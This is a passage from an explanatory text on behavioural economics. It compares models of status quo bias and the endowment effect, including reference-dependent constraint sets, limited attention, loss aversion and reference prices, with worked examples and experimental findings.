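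The 2005 version gives *Q*(*r*) more structure. The person judges options by several criteria and rules out anything worse than *r* on even one of them. Her utility from an option is the sum of its scores on these criteria. Suppose the saver judges funds by safety and return, and can also choose a fourth fund, *w*.

| Fund | Safety | Return | Total | Seen from *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* | 4 | 2 | 6 | her default |
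| *x* | 3 | 5 | 8 | less safe, so she rules it out |
| *y* | 1 | 3 | 4 | less safe, so she rules it out |
| *w* | 4 | 3 | 7 | acceptable |

With no default she picks *x*. With *r* as her default she picks *w*, even though *w* is not the default. A default that only attracts attention to itself cannot cause this switch. The general version also allows for a less strict saver, who might accept losing one point of safety and so choose *x*.

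### Why a constraint belongs to the utility channel

A constraint set is formally the same as a consideration set, since in both cases the person picks the best option from part of the menu. The interpretations differ because a constrained saver has seen fund *x* and won't take it, whereas a saver with limited attention may not know that *x* is there.

*Q*(*r*) also differs formally from a consideration set, which can change with the menu, because it depends only on the reference point. In *A Theory of Reference Point Formation*, Kıbrıs, Masatlioglu and Suleymanov (2018) can therefore rewrite the constraint as a utility function that equals *U*(*x*) for every option inside *Q*(*r*) and the same very low number for every option outside it. With *r* as the reference point, the four funds might have utilities of 6 for *r*, 7 for *w*, and 0 for *x* and *y*. Someone who maximises this function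 makes the same choices as someone who obeys the constraint, and she always satisfies menu consistency.

The classification still depends partly on interpretation, since a saver who never thinks of *x* when *r* is her default makes the same choices as one who refuses *x*, until someone points out *x* to both. The theory also doesn't explain why people rule options out, though Dean and colleagues mention transaction costs, loss aversion and fear of regret as possible reasons.

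Keeping *U* fixed gives an economist one ranking for judging whether a change helps someone, whereas loss aversion gives a different ranking for each reference point. Judged by *U*, the saver would be better off in *x*. But if she refuses *x* because switching is a real burden, *U* leaves out that burden, and moving her could harm her.

### How constraints differ from loss aversion

Under loss aversion, owners always ask more for a mug than buyers offer. Masatlioglu and Ok show that a constraint on choice need not produce this gap. Suppose someone would value a mug and $5 equally if she had no reference point. If she would trade the mug for $5 and $5 for the mug, her buying and selling prices are both $5. She may still refuse to leave other starting points, such as two mugs. The absence of a price gap among experienced traders is therefore evidence against loss aversion, but not against every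 form of status quo bias.

Loss aversion can even make a person less likely to keep something because she has it. This requires diminishing sensitivity, the part of prospect theory in which each further dollar gained or lost matters less. In an example from Masatlioglu and Ok, a gain of *m* dollars is worth *m*^0.8, gaining a mug is worth 1 and losing one is worth −2. Someone who starts with nothing slightly prefers a mug and $100, worth 40.81, to $103, worth 40.76. Once she has the mug and the $100, she would swap them for $103, because the $3 gain is worth 2.41, which outweighs the loss of the mug. Finding that people choose an option less often when it is the default would therefore not count against every version of prospect theory.

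In the constraint model, if a person would leave her reference point for any of the other options, it has no influence on which one she takes. Masatlioglu and Ok illustrate this restriction with someone who must choose between jobs in Boston and San Diego and would otherwise be homeless. Homelessness is so bad that it should not affect how she compares the two cities. They concede that the restriction is less convincing if she already works in New York and would happily leave for either job, because working in one big city on the East Coast might make her favour another. The model cannot allow for this, because a constraint can only exclude San Diego, not make it slightly less attractive. Masatlioglu and Ok cite an experiment by Masatlioglu and Uler (2013) in which 75 to 85 percent of subjects, depending on the treatment, behaved as the restriction requires.

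### When an endowment points to its category

In the model so far, the endowment is the reference point. Amnon Maltz separated the two in *Exogenous Endowment-Endogenous Reference Point* (2020). He started from experiments in which people tended to keep a sure sum when the alternative was a gamble, and to keep a gamble with known odds when the alternative had unknown odds. They showed no such tendency when both options were of the same kind.

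Maltz assumes that options fall into categories and that people find comparisons within a category easy. Someone who owns *r* chooses in three steps:

1. She finds the best available option in the same category as *r*. Call it *r*′.
2. She takes *r*′ as her reference point and rules out everything outside *Q*(*r*′).
3. She picks the best remaining option.

If every option belongs to one category, she finds the best one in the first step and takes it, so there is no status quo bias. When there are several categories, she may give up her endowment but still choose from its category, which Maltz calls category bias.

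*Rational Choice with Category Bias* (Maltz 2015), an earlier version of the paper, applies the model to investment. For illustration, suppose an investor has money in a current account that pays no interest. For $100 she can buy either a bond that pays $105 for certain or a stock that pays $130 in good times and $80 in bad times. Her best estimate is that good and bad times are equally likely, so the stock also pays $105 on average. She cares only about average payoffs, but she thinks the chance of good times could be as low as 45 percent, in which case the stock pays $102.50 on average. She will leave her reference point only for something that pays more on average under every estimate she takes seriously.

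Suppose the stock also costs $100. It is acceptable compared with the current account, because it gains $2.50 even under her most pessimistic estimate. But the bond is as safe as the account and pays more, so it becomes her reference point. The stock must now beat a guaranteed gain of $5 under that same estimate, so its price must fall below $97.50. At $97.50, its expected return is about 7.7 percent, compared with 5 percent for the bond. An economist who ignored the reference point would conclude that she dislikes risk.

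If the current account remained her reference point, she would need to be more pessimistic for such a premium to arise. She would have to think the chance of good times could be below 40 percent, because a $100 stock would lose money on average only below that level.

Maltz also uses jobs to show how his predictions differ from Masatlioglu and Ok's. A lecturer has a badly paid academic post. If she had no job, she would rank a job at a private firm first, a well-paid academic post second and her present post last. When she is offered both other jobs, she takes the well-paid academic post. In Masatlioglu and Ok's model, she must have ruled out the firm because of her present post, so she would stay in that post if the firm's were the only offer. In Maltz's model, she ruled it out because of the better academic post, so she might well take the firm's job if the better post were not available.

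The experimental support is thin. In an earlier draft under the same title, Maltz (2014) reports an online experiment in which 280 people chose among chocolates, pens and umbrellas. Starting with a black pen shifted answers towards pens in eight out of ten questions, and starting with a silver pen instead of a black one made no significant difference. This is what the model predicts. The type of chocolate people started with made no difference either, but this is weak evidence for the model because starting with chocolate did not draw people towards chocolate. In a laboratory version with 105 students, the results were nearly the reverse, with some effect of chocolate and almost none of the pen. Maltz also tried to test the prediction in the job example, using chocolates and a pen, but could not because the cheaper chocolate did not steer people towards the better one.

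Nor does a shared category guarantee an easy comparison: Geng's participants often kept a default even though every option was a sum of money.

### Constraints and attention together

Someone who obeys a constraint set satisfies menu consistency, so constraints alone cannot explain choice overload. The simplest attention model can explain choice overload, but not the saver's move from *x* to *w*. Dean and colleagues combined constraints with limited attention, and in laboratory choices between lotteries they found both choice overload and moves like the saver's.

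Someone in their model starts with the options she would notice on menu *S* without a reference point, *A*(*S*). She adds her reference point *r*, which she always notices, and removes everything she is unwilling to switch to. She then takes the best of what is left:

*c*(*S*, *r*) = the best option in (*A*(*S*) ∪ {*r*}) ∩ *Q*(*r*).

Without a reference point, she chooses the best option in *A*(*S*). As in the model with attention alone, if she notices an option on a menu, she still notices it when other options are removed. In the main version, she also notices both options when the menu has only two.

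Dean and colleagues proved that a person's choices fit this version if and only if they satisfy three axioms.

- **Pairwise transitivity.** If she picks *x* over *y* and *y* over *z* when she has no reference point, she picks *x* over *z*.
- **Contraction.** If she leaves *y* for *x* on a long menu, she also leaves *y* for *x* when they are the only two options.
- **Less is more.** Suppose she picks *x* from a short menu and *y* from a longer one that includes everything on the short menu. If *y* was not her reference point on the longer menu, she must have noticed it there, and so on the short menu too. If she has also shown that she is willing to take *y* from the reference point she had on the short menu, then she must prefer *x* to *y*, and she picks *x* over *y* when she has only those two and no reference point.

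Contraction is weaker than menu consistency because it allows choice overload.

An observer can infer each part of the model from different choices. A person's choices from pairs without a reference point reveal her preferences. If she ever chooses *x* over her reference point *r*, then *x* is in *Q*(*r*). If she ever picks *x* when it is not her reference point, she noticed it on that menu and would notice it on any shorter menu that includes it. Even without choices from pairs, a few observations may be enough to infer her preferences. Suppose that, with no reference point, she picks *x* from a short menu and *y* from a longer one, and that she picks *z* from the longer menu when *w* is her reference point. If all four options are on both menus, she must rank *x* above *y* and *y* above *z*. Limited attention is needed to explain the first two choices, and constraints are needed to explain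 why she picks *z* instead of *y* when *w* is her reference point.

### Full insurance in two steps

Dean and colleagues use insurance to show what the combination adds. A government wants people to buy full cover but must always let them stay uninsured. An uninsured person ranks full cover above basic cover and basic cover above none, but when all three are on offer she overlooks basic cover. She is also unwilling to go straight from no insurance to full cover, though she would accept full cover if she already had basic cover. One possible reason is the price. If basic cover costs $40 a month and full cover $80, and she refuses to raise her monthly spending by more than $50 at a time, she can move to full cover only after buying basic cover.

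| What she has | What is on offer | What she picks |
|---|---|---|
| no insurance | none or full | none |
| no insurance | none, basic or full | none |
| no insurance | none or basic | basic |
| basic cover | none, basic or full | full |

If the government offers every plan at once, she overlooks basic cover, which she would accept, and notices full cover, the better plan, but rejects it. She also rejects full cover if it is the only plan offered. To get her to full cover, the government has to offer basic cover first and withhold full cover until she has taken the basic plan.

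The four choices also show why she behaves this way. She switches from no insurance to basic cover and from basic cover to full cover, so she prefers full cover to basic and basic to none. She takes basic cover when she has no insurance, but not if full cover is also offered, so she must have overlooked basic cover on that menu. She did notice full cover there, because she chose it from the same three options when she had basic cover. Since she prefers full cover to no insurance, she must have ruled it out when she had none.

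Neither channel alone would require the government to change the menu. If she noticed everything, it could offer all three plans in both years, and she would choose basic cover in the first and full cover in the second. If she ruled nothing out, she would notice full cover in any menu from which she would choose it. She would then also notice it when the only alternative was no insurance, so the government could offer just those two options and she would buy full cover at once.

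The example needs the general form of the constraint set. In the 2005 version, if basic cover is at least as good as no insurance on every criterion, and full cover is at least as good as basic cover on every criterion, then full cover is at least as good as no insurance on every criterion, so she would accept it immediately. If there is instead a limit on how much she will give up in one move, she can accept two small steps but refuse a single move that combines them.

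The example also leaves out people who would take full cover at once and, under this policy, would have to wait for it. Dean and colleagues assume that the person does not think ahead. If she knew that basic cover would lead her to buy full cover, she might decline it.

Firms could use the same sequence. In another of their examples, a new telephone company first offers a rival's customers only a cheap introductory plan and mentions its main plan after they have switched. Dean and colleagues compare this with the supermarket chain Tesco's Baby Club, started in 1996, which gave expectant parents advice and discounts on baby products. According to a book on Tesco's marketing, 37 percent of British parents-to-be joined in its first two years, and members then outspent similar families by £40 million a year. But these parents chose to join, and discounts that bring people into a shop can raise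 their other spending without changing any reference point.

The model also assumes that a reference point does not affect whether a person notices the other options. Dean and colleagues point out that a model without this assumption could fit some of the same choices without any constraints, but would predict very little. If the assumption is wrong, some effects of the reference point on attention will be mistaken for constraints on choice. For example, if a vegetarian default stops a traveller from thinking of the beef, the model would imply that she is unwilling to switch to it. Kovach and Suleymanov's random attention allows for this possibility.

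### When the menu supplies the reference point

In the models above, the reference point comes first and helps to determine what a person notices or accepts. Kıbrıs and colleagues reverse the order, so that attention determines the reference point. In their theory, a person ranks options by how conspicuous they are, and the most conspicuous option on the menu becomes her reference point. She then considers the whole menu and picks the option with the highest utility given that reference point, so the reference point affects her choice through utility.

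Suppose a shopper compares laptops by speed and battery life, with a λ of 2. Laptop B scores 10 for speed and 20 for battery life, and laptop C scores 20 and 11. She notices B more readily than C, so if these are the only two laptops, B is her reference point. Switching to C would gain her 10 points of speed and lose her 9 of battery life. The value of switching is 10 − (2 × 9) = −8, so she takes B.

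The shop now puts laptop A, which scores 18 and 9, at the front of the display, where it is the most conspicuous of the three. Measured against A, laptop B is worth 11 − (2 × 8) = −5 and laptop C is worth 2 + 2 = 4, so she takes C. She would never buy A when C is available, but A's presence changes her choice. This is the attraction effect, in which adding an inferior option helps the option it most resembles. Loss aversion with a fixed reference point could not produce this effect, because her choices would satisfy menu consistency. Kőszegi and Rabin's preferred personal equilibrium cannot produce it either, because its reference point is the option the person plans to choose.

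In this theory, if a shopper's choice changes when the shop withdraws an option she did not pick, that option must have been her reference point, and so the most conspicuous option on the menu. Therefore, if withdrawing an unchosen A changes her choice on some menu that includes B, withdrawing an unchosen B can never change her choice on a menu that includes A. Kıbrıs and colleagues call this the single reversal axiom and prove that choices fit the theory if and only if they satisfy it. An experimenter can refute the theory by finding one reversal from withdrawing A and one from withdrawing B on such menus, without knowing in advance what the shopper finds conspicuous. The theory gives ownership no special role, so an endowment matters only if it is the most conspicuous option.

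Kıbrıs and colleagues also note that any choices their theory explains would fit the attention filter described by Masatlioglu and colleagues. The shopper might always prefer B to C but fail to notice B when A is on display. The axiom of Kıbrıs and colleagues also describes a model by Ravid and Steverson (2018) in which resisting a tempting option lowers people's utility. The shop would need to record which laptops she inspected to find out whether the display laptop changed how she judged B or kept her from noticing it.

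## Explanations that need neither channel

In every model so far, the starting point changes what a person values, accepts or notices. Sceptics think much of the evidence has simpler causes, which don't require ownership to change what people value or notice. People may misunderstand an experiment, refuse a price that looks like a bad deal, lack practice at trading, or leave things as they are because neither option is clearly better.

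### Misunderstood instructions

Many price experiments use the BDM procedure, which Becker, DeGroot and Marschak proposed in 1964. A seller states the lowest price she would accept. A random draw then sets the actual price, and she sells if it is at least as high as the price she stated. Her best strategy is to state her true minimum, because her answer affects whether she sells but not the price she gets. If a mug is worth $4 to her and she states $6, a draw of $5 leaves her with a mug she would rather have sold.

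Someone used to haggling may still ask too much as a seller and offer too little as a buyer. Suppose everyone values the mug at $4, sellers add $1.50 and buyers take off $1.50. The experimenter records prices of $5.50 and $2.50, a ratio of more than two, although nobody's valuation depends on ownership. The token markets of Kahneman and colleagues are evidence against general confusion, since the same students traded tokens freely. But a token has an obvious value, and a student who is unsure what a mug is worth to her may fall back on bargaining habits.

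In a 2005 experiment, Plott and Zeiler kept decisions anonymous, elicited prices with BDM and explained the mechanism at length. Before pricing a mug, each subject practiced by pricing 14 lotteries for real money. Four of these paid a small sum for certain, so anyone who gave a different price had clearly misunderstood the mechanism. Two had uncertain prizes and small stakes, and eight had larger stakes. With these controls, the gap between buying and selling prices for mugs disappeared. It returned when Plott and Zeiler went back to the older procedure.

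In 2007 Plott and Zeiler made a similar case against exchange experiments like Knetsch's. A student may see the item she receives as a gift, or as a hint that the experimenter thinks it is the better of the two. Either would give her a reason to keep it even if she had no aversion to losses. When Plott and Zeiler removed these cues, people no longer favoured the item they started with, but they did under the traditional procedure.

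However, Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011), in *The Willingness to Pay—Willingness to Accept Gap*, pointed out that subjects in Plott and Zeiler's practice rounds had asked more for lotteries than they would pay for them, and that the published paper did not report this. They repeated the experiment and again found no gap for mugs but a persistent one for lotteries. If practice and clear instructions remove misunderstanding, it is odd that they work only for mugs.

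Plott and Zeiler (2010), in *Endowment Effect Theory, Subject Misconceptions and Enhancement Effect Theory*, replied that they had never claimed to remove every gap. Their target was the theory that preferences have a kink at whatever a person owns, which its developers had stated for choices without risk. The lottery rounds were training, with no practice before them, and they produced a substantial number of irrational prices. Buyers and sellers also seemed to hold different beliefs about the odds. If a seller thinks a ticket is more likely to win than a buyer does, the two are in effect pricing different goods. In their published 2011 reply, they linked the lottery gaps to unstable attitudes towards uncertainty and maintained that all the mug data contradict the theory.

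The missing mug gap has other possible explanations. Isoni and colleagues suggested that subjects who have just won money in paid practice may spend it more freely, which would raise buyers' offers. Plott and Zeiler replied that the new data could not test this idea properly and that the idea did not fit the earlier literature. Under Kőszegi and Rabin's theory, the long explanation subjects received may have led them to expect to sell.

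The mug result has also failed to replicate. Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap*, followed the same design and again found a gap for lotteries, but this time they also found one for mugs. They used the practice lotteries, including two they added, to identify the subjects who understood the procedure best. Even people who never made a dominated choice in these lotteries, meaning one that another available choice was sure to match or beat, asked more for a mug than similar people would pay. They report the same result from a second experiment with USB sticks. *Game form misconceptions are not necessary* describes a test of the same question, using a design that identifies whether each subject understood BDM.

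Misunderstanding probably inflates some price gaps, and differences in procedure help to explain why laboratories disagree. The cues Plott and Zeiler found in exchange experiments make it hard to read Knetsch's 89 and 10 percent as a measure of loss aversion. But misunderstanding does not explain the gap among people who showed that they had understood. It also does not easily explain why choosers in Kahneman and colleagues' experiment, who faced the same decisions as sellers, named prices less than half as high, because the instructions would have to have confused only the people who already had a mug.

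### Refusing a bad deal

A person can understand the procedure and still refuse to sell a mug for less than it costs in the shop. Richard Thaler showed in 1985 that people care about the terms of a deal as well as the goods. He asked people to imagine lying on a beach while a friend offered to fetch them a beer. On average, they would pay $2.65 if the friend was going to a fancy hotel but only $1.50 if he was going to a run-down grocery, though they would drink the same beer in the same place.

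Weaver and Frederick (2012), in *A Reference Price Theory of the Endowment Effect*, attribute the gap between selling and buying prices to people's reluctance to trade at a price that seems bad to them. Let *v* be what an item is worth to someone and *r* the price she thinks of as normal, usually the market price. If *r* is above *v*, a seller would feel cheated selling at *v*, so she asks for more. If *r* is below *v*, a buyer would feel she was overpaying at *v*, so she offers less. In the strictest version, the selling price is the larger of *v* and *r* and the buying price is the smaller.

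| Normal price | Her selling price | Her buying price |
|---|---|---|
| $4 | $4 | $2 |
| $2 | $2 | $2 |
| $1 | $2 | $1 |

Most people would not pay the shop price for an item an experimenter happened to pick, so *r* is usually above *v*. The gap should therefore be on the sellers' side, where Kahneman and colleagues found it. The sellers in their first experiment asked for a little less than the bookstore price.

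Weaver and Frederick's theory still has a reference point and relies on a kind of loss aversion. But in their account the reference point is a price, and owning the mug does not change what it is worth to its owner.

To test the theory, they varied ownership and the normal price separately. In the first experiment, 125 people chose their favourite of four kinds of candy, and some of them received a box of it. Some read that a local cinema sold the candy for $4.00, and others that a Target store sold it for $1.49. Both statements were true. Because the cinema might also have made people think of eating candy at a film, a second experiment with 155 people used mechanical pencils and changed only the price sticker. Both experiments used the BDM procedure to determine trades.

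| Item | Stated price | Average selling price | Average buying price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candy | $4.00 | $2.88 | $1.54 |
| Candy | $1.49 | $1.58 | $1.20 |
| Pencil | $2.29 | $1.51 | $0.68 |
| Pencil | $0.79 | $0.82 | $0.92 |

Lowering the stated price shrank the gap until it was no longer significant, mostly because sellers asked for less. Buyers did not offer significantly more when the stated price was higher, which counts against the explanation that people simply took a high price as a sign of quality.

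Unlike the usual account, the theory also predicts a gap when the normal price is well below what people think an item is worth, this time because buyers lower their offers. Few familiar goods have a believable price that low, so Weaver and Frederick used a lottery ticket with a one-in-three chance of $2.50. One group read a reminder that the ticket would probably be worth nothing, another that such tickets win 83 cents on average, and a third that it could win as much as $2.50. Selling prices were about twice buying prices in the first group, nearly equal to them in the second, and almost twice as high in the third. The gap came from lower offers by buyers in the first group and higher demands by sellers in the third.

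These reminders were not really prices, and each also drew attention to one outcome of the lottery, which could support an explanation based on attention. But a reminder that the ticket may pay nothing should make it less appealing to owners too, and their prices did not fall below those in the middle group.

Achtypi, Ashby and colleagues (2020), in *The Endowment Effect and Beliefs About the Market*, asked what buyers and sellers believed about prices. They first gathered 13 studies in which both groups had seen an item's shop price. Both groups valued the item below that price, but the sellers' valuations were closer to it in all 13 studies.

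They then ran the usual experiment with a university water bottle that cost £6.99 in the campus shop. The 36 sellers asked for a median of £4.00 and the 40 buyers offered a median of £1.00. After naming a price, each person looked at a row of bottles that represented the whole market, from cheapest to most expensive, and estimated the price of a bottle at nine points along the row. The three most accurate people won prizes of up to £15. Owners and non-owners gave similar estimates, and the data were about 4.5 times as likely if ownership did not affect these beliefs as if it did.

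In a second experiment, Achtypi and colleagues also asked participants how good the item was compared with similar ones. Someone who puts a mug at the 80th percentile for quality, and thinks a mug at the 80th percentile for price costs $6.50, should regard $6.50 as the right price. Ownership did not change beliefs about quality or the price calculated this way. Sellers asked for roughly that price, while buyers offered much less. On this reading, sellers base their price on the market, while buyers base theirs on how much they want the item.

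The seller is right to turn down £3 for the bottle if she can sell it elsewhere for £4, however little she wants it. But if she cannot sell it elsewhere and it is worth £1 to her, refusing £3 costs her £2. Achtypi and colleagues lean towards calling such refusals rational, while Weaver and Frederick attribute them to an aversion to bad deals. The experiments with bottles and candy cannot distinguish between these interpretations.

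The findings on beliefs are a problem for any theory in which owners come to think their mug is better than other mugs. They are less of a problem for loss aversion, which does not assume that owners think this. An owner can know exactly what her mug costs and how it compares with others and still hate to part with it.

Reference prices explain why sellers' prices are close to shop prices, why buyers and sellers name similar prices for tokens with a fixed redemption value, and why choosers, who are not selling anything, name low prices. They could also explain why the chance of a forced trade barely changed prices in Goette and colleagues' first experiment, since it does not change what a mug costs. They do little to explain Knetsch's swaps, where nobody named a price, or why owners in Morewedge and colleagues' experiment offered more than non-owners for a mug.

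### Two prices from one person

Most studies compare a group of sellers with a separate group of buyers, so they cannot show whether a person who asks a high price to sell also offers a low price to buy. In *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023) collected both prices from each of 4,000 American adults, using representative online surveys with real payments between 2015 and 2020. Participants priced lottery tickets, such as one with an even chance of 10,000 points (about $10) or nothing.

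They chose lotteries as the most favorable test for loss aversion. A person might have one λ for mugs and another for money. But lottery tickets are both bought with money and paid out in money, so a single λ should govern her buying price, selling price and attitude to gambles that involve losses.

In the simplest version of one such model, third-generation prospect theory, a person sells a ticket with an even chance of *h* or nothing for *h*λ/(1 + λ) and buys it for *h*/(1 + λ). If *h* is 10,000 points, the prices are as follows.

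| λ | Selling price | Buying price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 6,667 | 3,333 |
| 3 | 7,500 | 2,500 |

The two prices always add up to 10,000, so across people they should be perfectly negatively correlated. Kőszegi and Rabin's model with η = 1 gives the same buying prices but a selling price of 5,000 for everyone. Differences in taste for risk push the correlation up, because someone who likes gambles names higher prices in both roles. The correlation can be near zero only if the two effects happen to cancel.

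Chapman and colleagues found an endowment effect. On average, people asked for 90 percent of a ticket's expected value to sell it and offered 68 percent to buy it. Of the participants, 58 percent asked more than they offered, 12 percent named the same price twice and 30 percent asked less. But the correlation between the two prices was only −0.11, even after correcting for careless or noisy answers. People's prices for two different tickets agreed well when they priced both as buyers or both as sellers, so noise was not the main reason for the low correlation.

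This counts against more than one model. If buyers feel no loss over money, as the choosers' prices suggested, each person's selling price is λ*v* and their buying price is *v*. People who like lottery tickets should then name high prices in both roles, and the correlation between the two prices should be clearly positive.

Chapman and colleagues also measured loss aversion in three direct ways. One was to ask how large a possible loss a person would accept in an even gamble that might also win her 5,000 points. Someone with a λ of 2 who is otherwise risk-neutral should accept a loss of up to 2,500 points. On two of the measures, loss aversion was not significantly related to the size of the price gap. On the third, more loss-averse people had smaller gaps, the opposite of the prediction. Only about half the participants counted as loss-averse.

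People who asked a lot for a ticket also gave high answers when Chapman and colleagues fixed a gamble and asked what sure sum they would take instead, with a correlation of up to 0.66. People who offered a lot for a ticket tended to accept risk readily when the questions fixed a sum of money and varied the gamble. Answers to the two kinds of question were nearly unrelated. One explanation is that people treat the fixed option as if they already had it, so the first kind of question is like selling a gamble and the second is like buying one. This is a strong form of reference dependence, but it doesn't come from loss aversion.

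Chapman and colleagues judge that two theories fit best. One is cautious utility, in which people are unsure how to trade one good against another and guard against making a mistake. If a woman thinks an object may be worth anything from $2 to $5 to her, she will not sell it for less than $5 or buy it for more than $2. The theory does not require people with a high upper figure to have a high or a low bottom one, so the two prices can be unrelated across people. Doubt about how to weigh gains against losses makes her avoid gambles that mix them, but she may have that doubt without being unsure what the object is worth to her.

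The second explanation is salience theory, described in the previous section. It fits only if people who overweight losses tend to be less swayed by salience in other choices. Reference prices would also produce unrelated buying and selling prices if the normal price and the personal value were independent. So would theories in which buyers and sellers think of different facts. Chapman and colleagues do not settle which of these explanations is right.

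The result does not hold for every group. The correlation between the two prices was 0.32 among people who scored in the top 5 percent on a short intelligence test, and 0.16 in a sample of University of Pittsburgh students. Dean and Ortoleva (2019) had found that more loss-averse undergraduates at Brown University showed larger price gaps, and the Pittsburgh students showed a weak version of this pattern in one of six comparisons. Much of the evidence for loss aversion comes from students at selective universities, and loss aversion may describe them better than it describes other people.

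Results from lotteries also cannot settle what happens with objects such as mugs. Gächter, Johnson and Herrmann (2022) found the predicted link between loss aversion and the price gap for a physical object among Germans who were not students. Fehr and Kübler (2022) found no such link in a representative German sample, though their lotteries were hypothetical. The usual explanation is therefore in serious doubt for lottery tickets, and weaker than it was for objects, where the evidence is mixed.

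### Practice at trading

If reluctance to trade comes from unfamiliarity, people who trade for a living should not show it, and List's sports card dealers, described earlier, did not. Experience might have removed their reluctance, but people who never minded parting with things may also be more likely to become dealers.

In a 2010 experiment, Dirk Engelmann and Guillaume Hollard gave participants experience of trading. They distinguished doubt about which item one prefers from doubt about trading itself, such as a fear that the exchange will go wrong or that the other person knows something one doesn't. In the training rounds, some people had to trade and others were free to refuse. Those who had to trade showed no reluctance in a later exchange test. This suggests that people who avoid trading never find out that it is harmless. That may be why Kahneman and colleagues' students learned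 so little from four rounds of mug markets, since few of them ever traded.

Trading experience appears to narrow the gap between buying and selling prices by lowering what sellers ask. Chapman and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Tong and colleagues in which people with trading experience asked less for consumer goods than others did but offered about the same. That would fit a fading pain of loss, but also traders having learned to accept mediocre deals.

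Doubt about trading explains the exchange experiments better than it explains the gap between buying and selling prices for lotteries, which persisted through 14 rounds of paid practice. It is also hard to apply to a pension default, because the fund provider is not a stranger offering a swap, and switching funds is not a bargain in which one side can lose out to the other.

### Inertia

Someone offered a swap of her coin for another of equal value will probably keep her own. She has no reason to trade, though she would feel no loss if she did. David Gal and Derek Rucker argued in 2018 that much of the evidence for loss aversion is of this kind. In the standard experiments, keeping the item means doing nothing and giving it up means doing something, so a preference for inaction looks like a fear of losing. They concluded that losses do not generally weigh more than gains.

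Inertia would explain why some people who answered Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questions kept the status quo whatever it was. It would also explain the head start that Sheng and colleagues estimated for doing nothing. Inertia can affect choices most when people have no firm preference, as may have been true of many of Knetsch's students.

In models of incomplete preferences, which Chapman and colleagues also discuss, the idea becomes a rule that a person who cannot confidently compare two options stays where she is until she finds one she is sure is better. Masatlioglu and Ok's constraint sets are one version of this rule. In that form, inertia is less of an alternative to the utility channel than it first appears, because the starting point again determines which options she will accept.

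The replies to Gal and Rucker granted part of their case. Itamar Simonson and Ran Kivetz defended loss aversion but argued that it depends on circumstances, and Tory Higgins and Nira Liberman called for more care in identifying which reference point people use. Kellen Mrkva and colleagues (2020) tested for loss aversion in five samples totaling more than 17,000 people. People who knew more about a product were less loss-averse about it, but people at every level of knowledge were loss-averse on average. This is in tension with Chapman and colleagues' finding that only about half of Americans are loss-averse.

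Inertia explains a refusal to swap more easily than it explains a price gap. Many owners in Kahneman and colleagues' experiments turned down several dollars more than the mug seemed to be worth to people without one. Inertia can explain a difference that large only if people are very unsure what a mug is worth to them. It also predicts that people will keep bad things as readily as good ones, but Brenner and colleagues' subjects preferred to swap bad things, at least when the choice was hypothetical.

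The bonus experiments are even harder to explain without either channel. Teachers have to teach whether the bonus comes first or last, and those who make no extra effort end up with the same pay either way. Yet in the experiment by Fryer and colleagues, only the teachers who got the bonus first and could lose it raised their pupils' scores.

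## Three patterns of choice that tell the models apart

Nearly every model described so far can explain a saver who keeps her default fund. Economists tell the models apart by looking for patterns of choice that are possible under some models but not others. The first is refusing a swap when there are only two options. The second is choice overload, in which a person gives up her reference option when the menu is short but keeps it when the menu is longer. The third is a reversal between other options, in which a new reference point changes her choice from one option to another, although neither is the reference point.

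### What each model allows

| Model | Refusing a swap between two options | Choice overload | Reversal between other options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | yes | no | yes |
| Constraint sets | yes | no | yes |
| Attribute weights set by the reference option | yes | no | yes |
| Reference option always noticed, other attention unchanged | only if she overlooks the other item | yes | no |
| Reference option also steers attention | only if she overlooks the other item | yes, if options compete for attention | yes |
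| Decision avoidance | yes | yes | no |
| Constraint sets with limited attention | yes | yes | yes |

In models based on loss aversion, constraint sets or attribute weights, people refuse a swap because their reference point makes the other item look worse or rules it out. None of these models allows overload, because all satisfy menu consistency. They do allow reversals, since a new reference point can lower one option's value by more than another's, or rule out one but not the other.

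If instead the reference option's only effect is that a person notices it, she keeps the worse of two items only if she overlooks the better one. She may miss an option on a long menu that she would notice on a short one, so overload is possible but reversals are not. If the reference option also affects which other options she notices, as the default meal does for Kovach and Suleymanov's traveller, reversals become possible again, but overload can then occur only if options compete for her attention.

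Decision avoidance is the idea that people keep what they have to escape a difficult choice. In one version, a person gives up her default only if she thinks one option is better than all the others. A saver whose default is fund *r* may be sure that *x* is better than *r* but unable to compare *x* with *y*. She takes *x* if it is the only alternative, but keeps *r* if *y* is also offered, which is an example of overload. Because she always ends up with either the clear winner or her default, changing the default can't switch her from one non-default fund to another.

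Dean and colleagues' model combines constraint sets with limited attention. It allows all three patterns, which makes it harder to refute, but it still rules out some choices. For example, in this model, making an option the status quo never causes a person to abandon it, so the model can't explain a driver who would swap a fine for traffic school and would also swap traffic school for a fine.

These predictions are about one person, but many experiments compare groups whose members have different tastes. Two of the predictions also hold for groups. If every member satisfies menu consistency, the share keeping *r* cannot rise as the menu grows. If no member can show a reversal, making *r* the status quo either leaves each member's choice unchanged or moves it to *r*, so no other option's share can rise. Differences in taste cannot produce either rise if the groups are alike, but they can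 easily hide one, so failing to find a rise is much weaker evidence than finding one.

### Refusing a swap

Pure attention models cannot easily explain the endowment effect in Knetsch's experiment with mugs and chocolate bars, since his students could hardly have overlooked the item on offer. Without constraint sets, the main model of Dean and colleagues predicts no endowment effect there, because it assumes that people notice both options on a two-item menu.

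Knetsch's percentages still do not show how any one student would behave. Most of the 89 percent who kept a mug may have liked mugs anyway, since 56 percent of those who chose freely took one. The share of owners who kept their item exceeded the share of free choosers who took it by 33 percentage points for mugs and 46 for chocolate, but the data do not identify which students account for the difference.

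Refused swaps also don't distinguish between loss aversion, constraints, attribute weights and decision avoidance, because all four predict that many students will keep what they have.

### Keeping the default on a longer menu

To test for overload, Dean and colleagues ran an experiment with lotteries at New York University in 2008. They set each person's status quo with the two-stage method described earlier, offering one good lottery and two poor ones in the first stage. In one round, the second stage offered the status quo and one alternative, and in another it offered the same two lotteries and 18 more. Each of the 18 was stochastically dominated by one of the original two, meaning it was worse for anyone who prefers more money to less, whatever their taste for risk. Subjects played out one of the lotteries they chose for real money.

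Four groups faced different lotteries. In one, the status quo paid $4 with 80 percent probability and $20 otherwise, and the alternative paid $13 with 70 percent probability and $1 otherwise. The experimenters dropped nine people who had picked one of the poor lotteries in the first stage, leaving 66.

| What the person did | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Made the same choice from both menus | 39 |
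| Kept the status quo only on the long menu | 19 |
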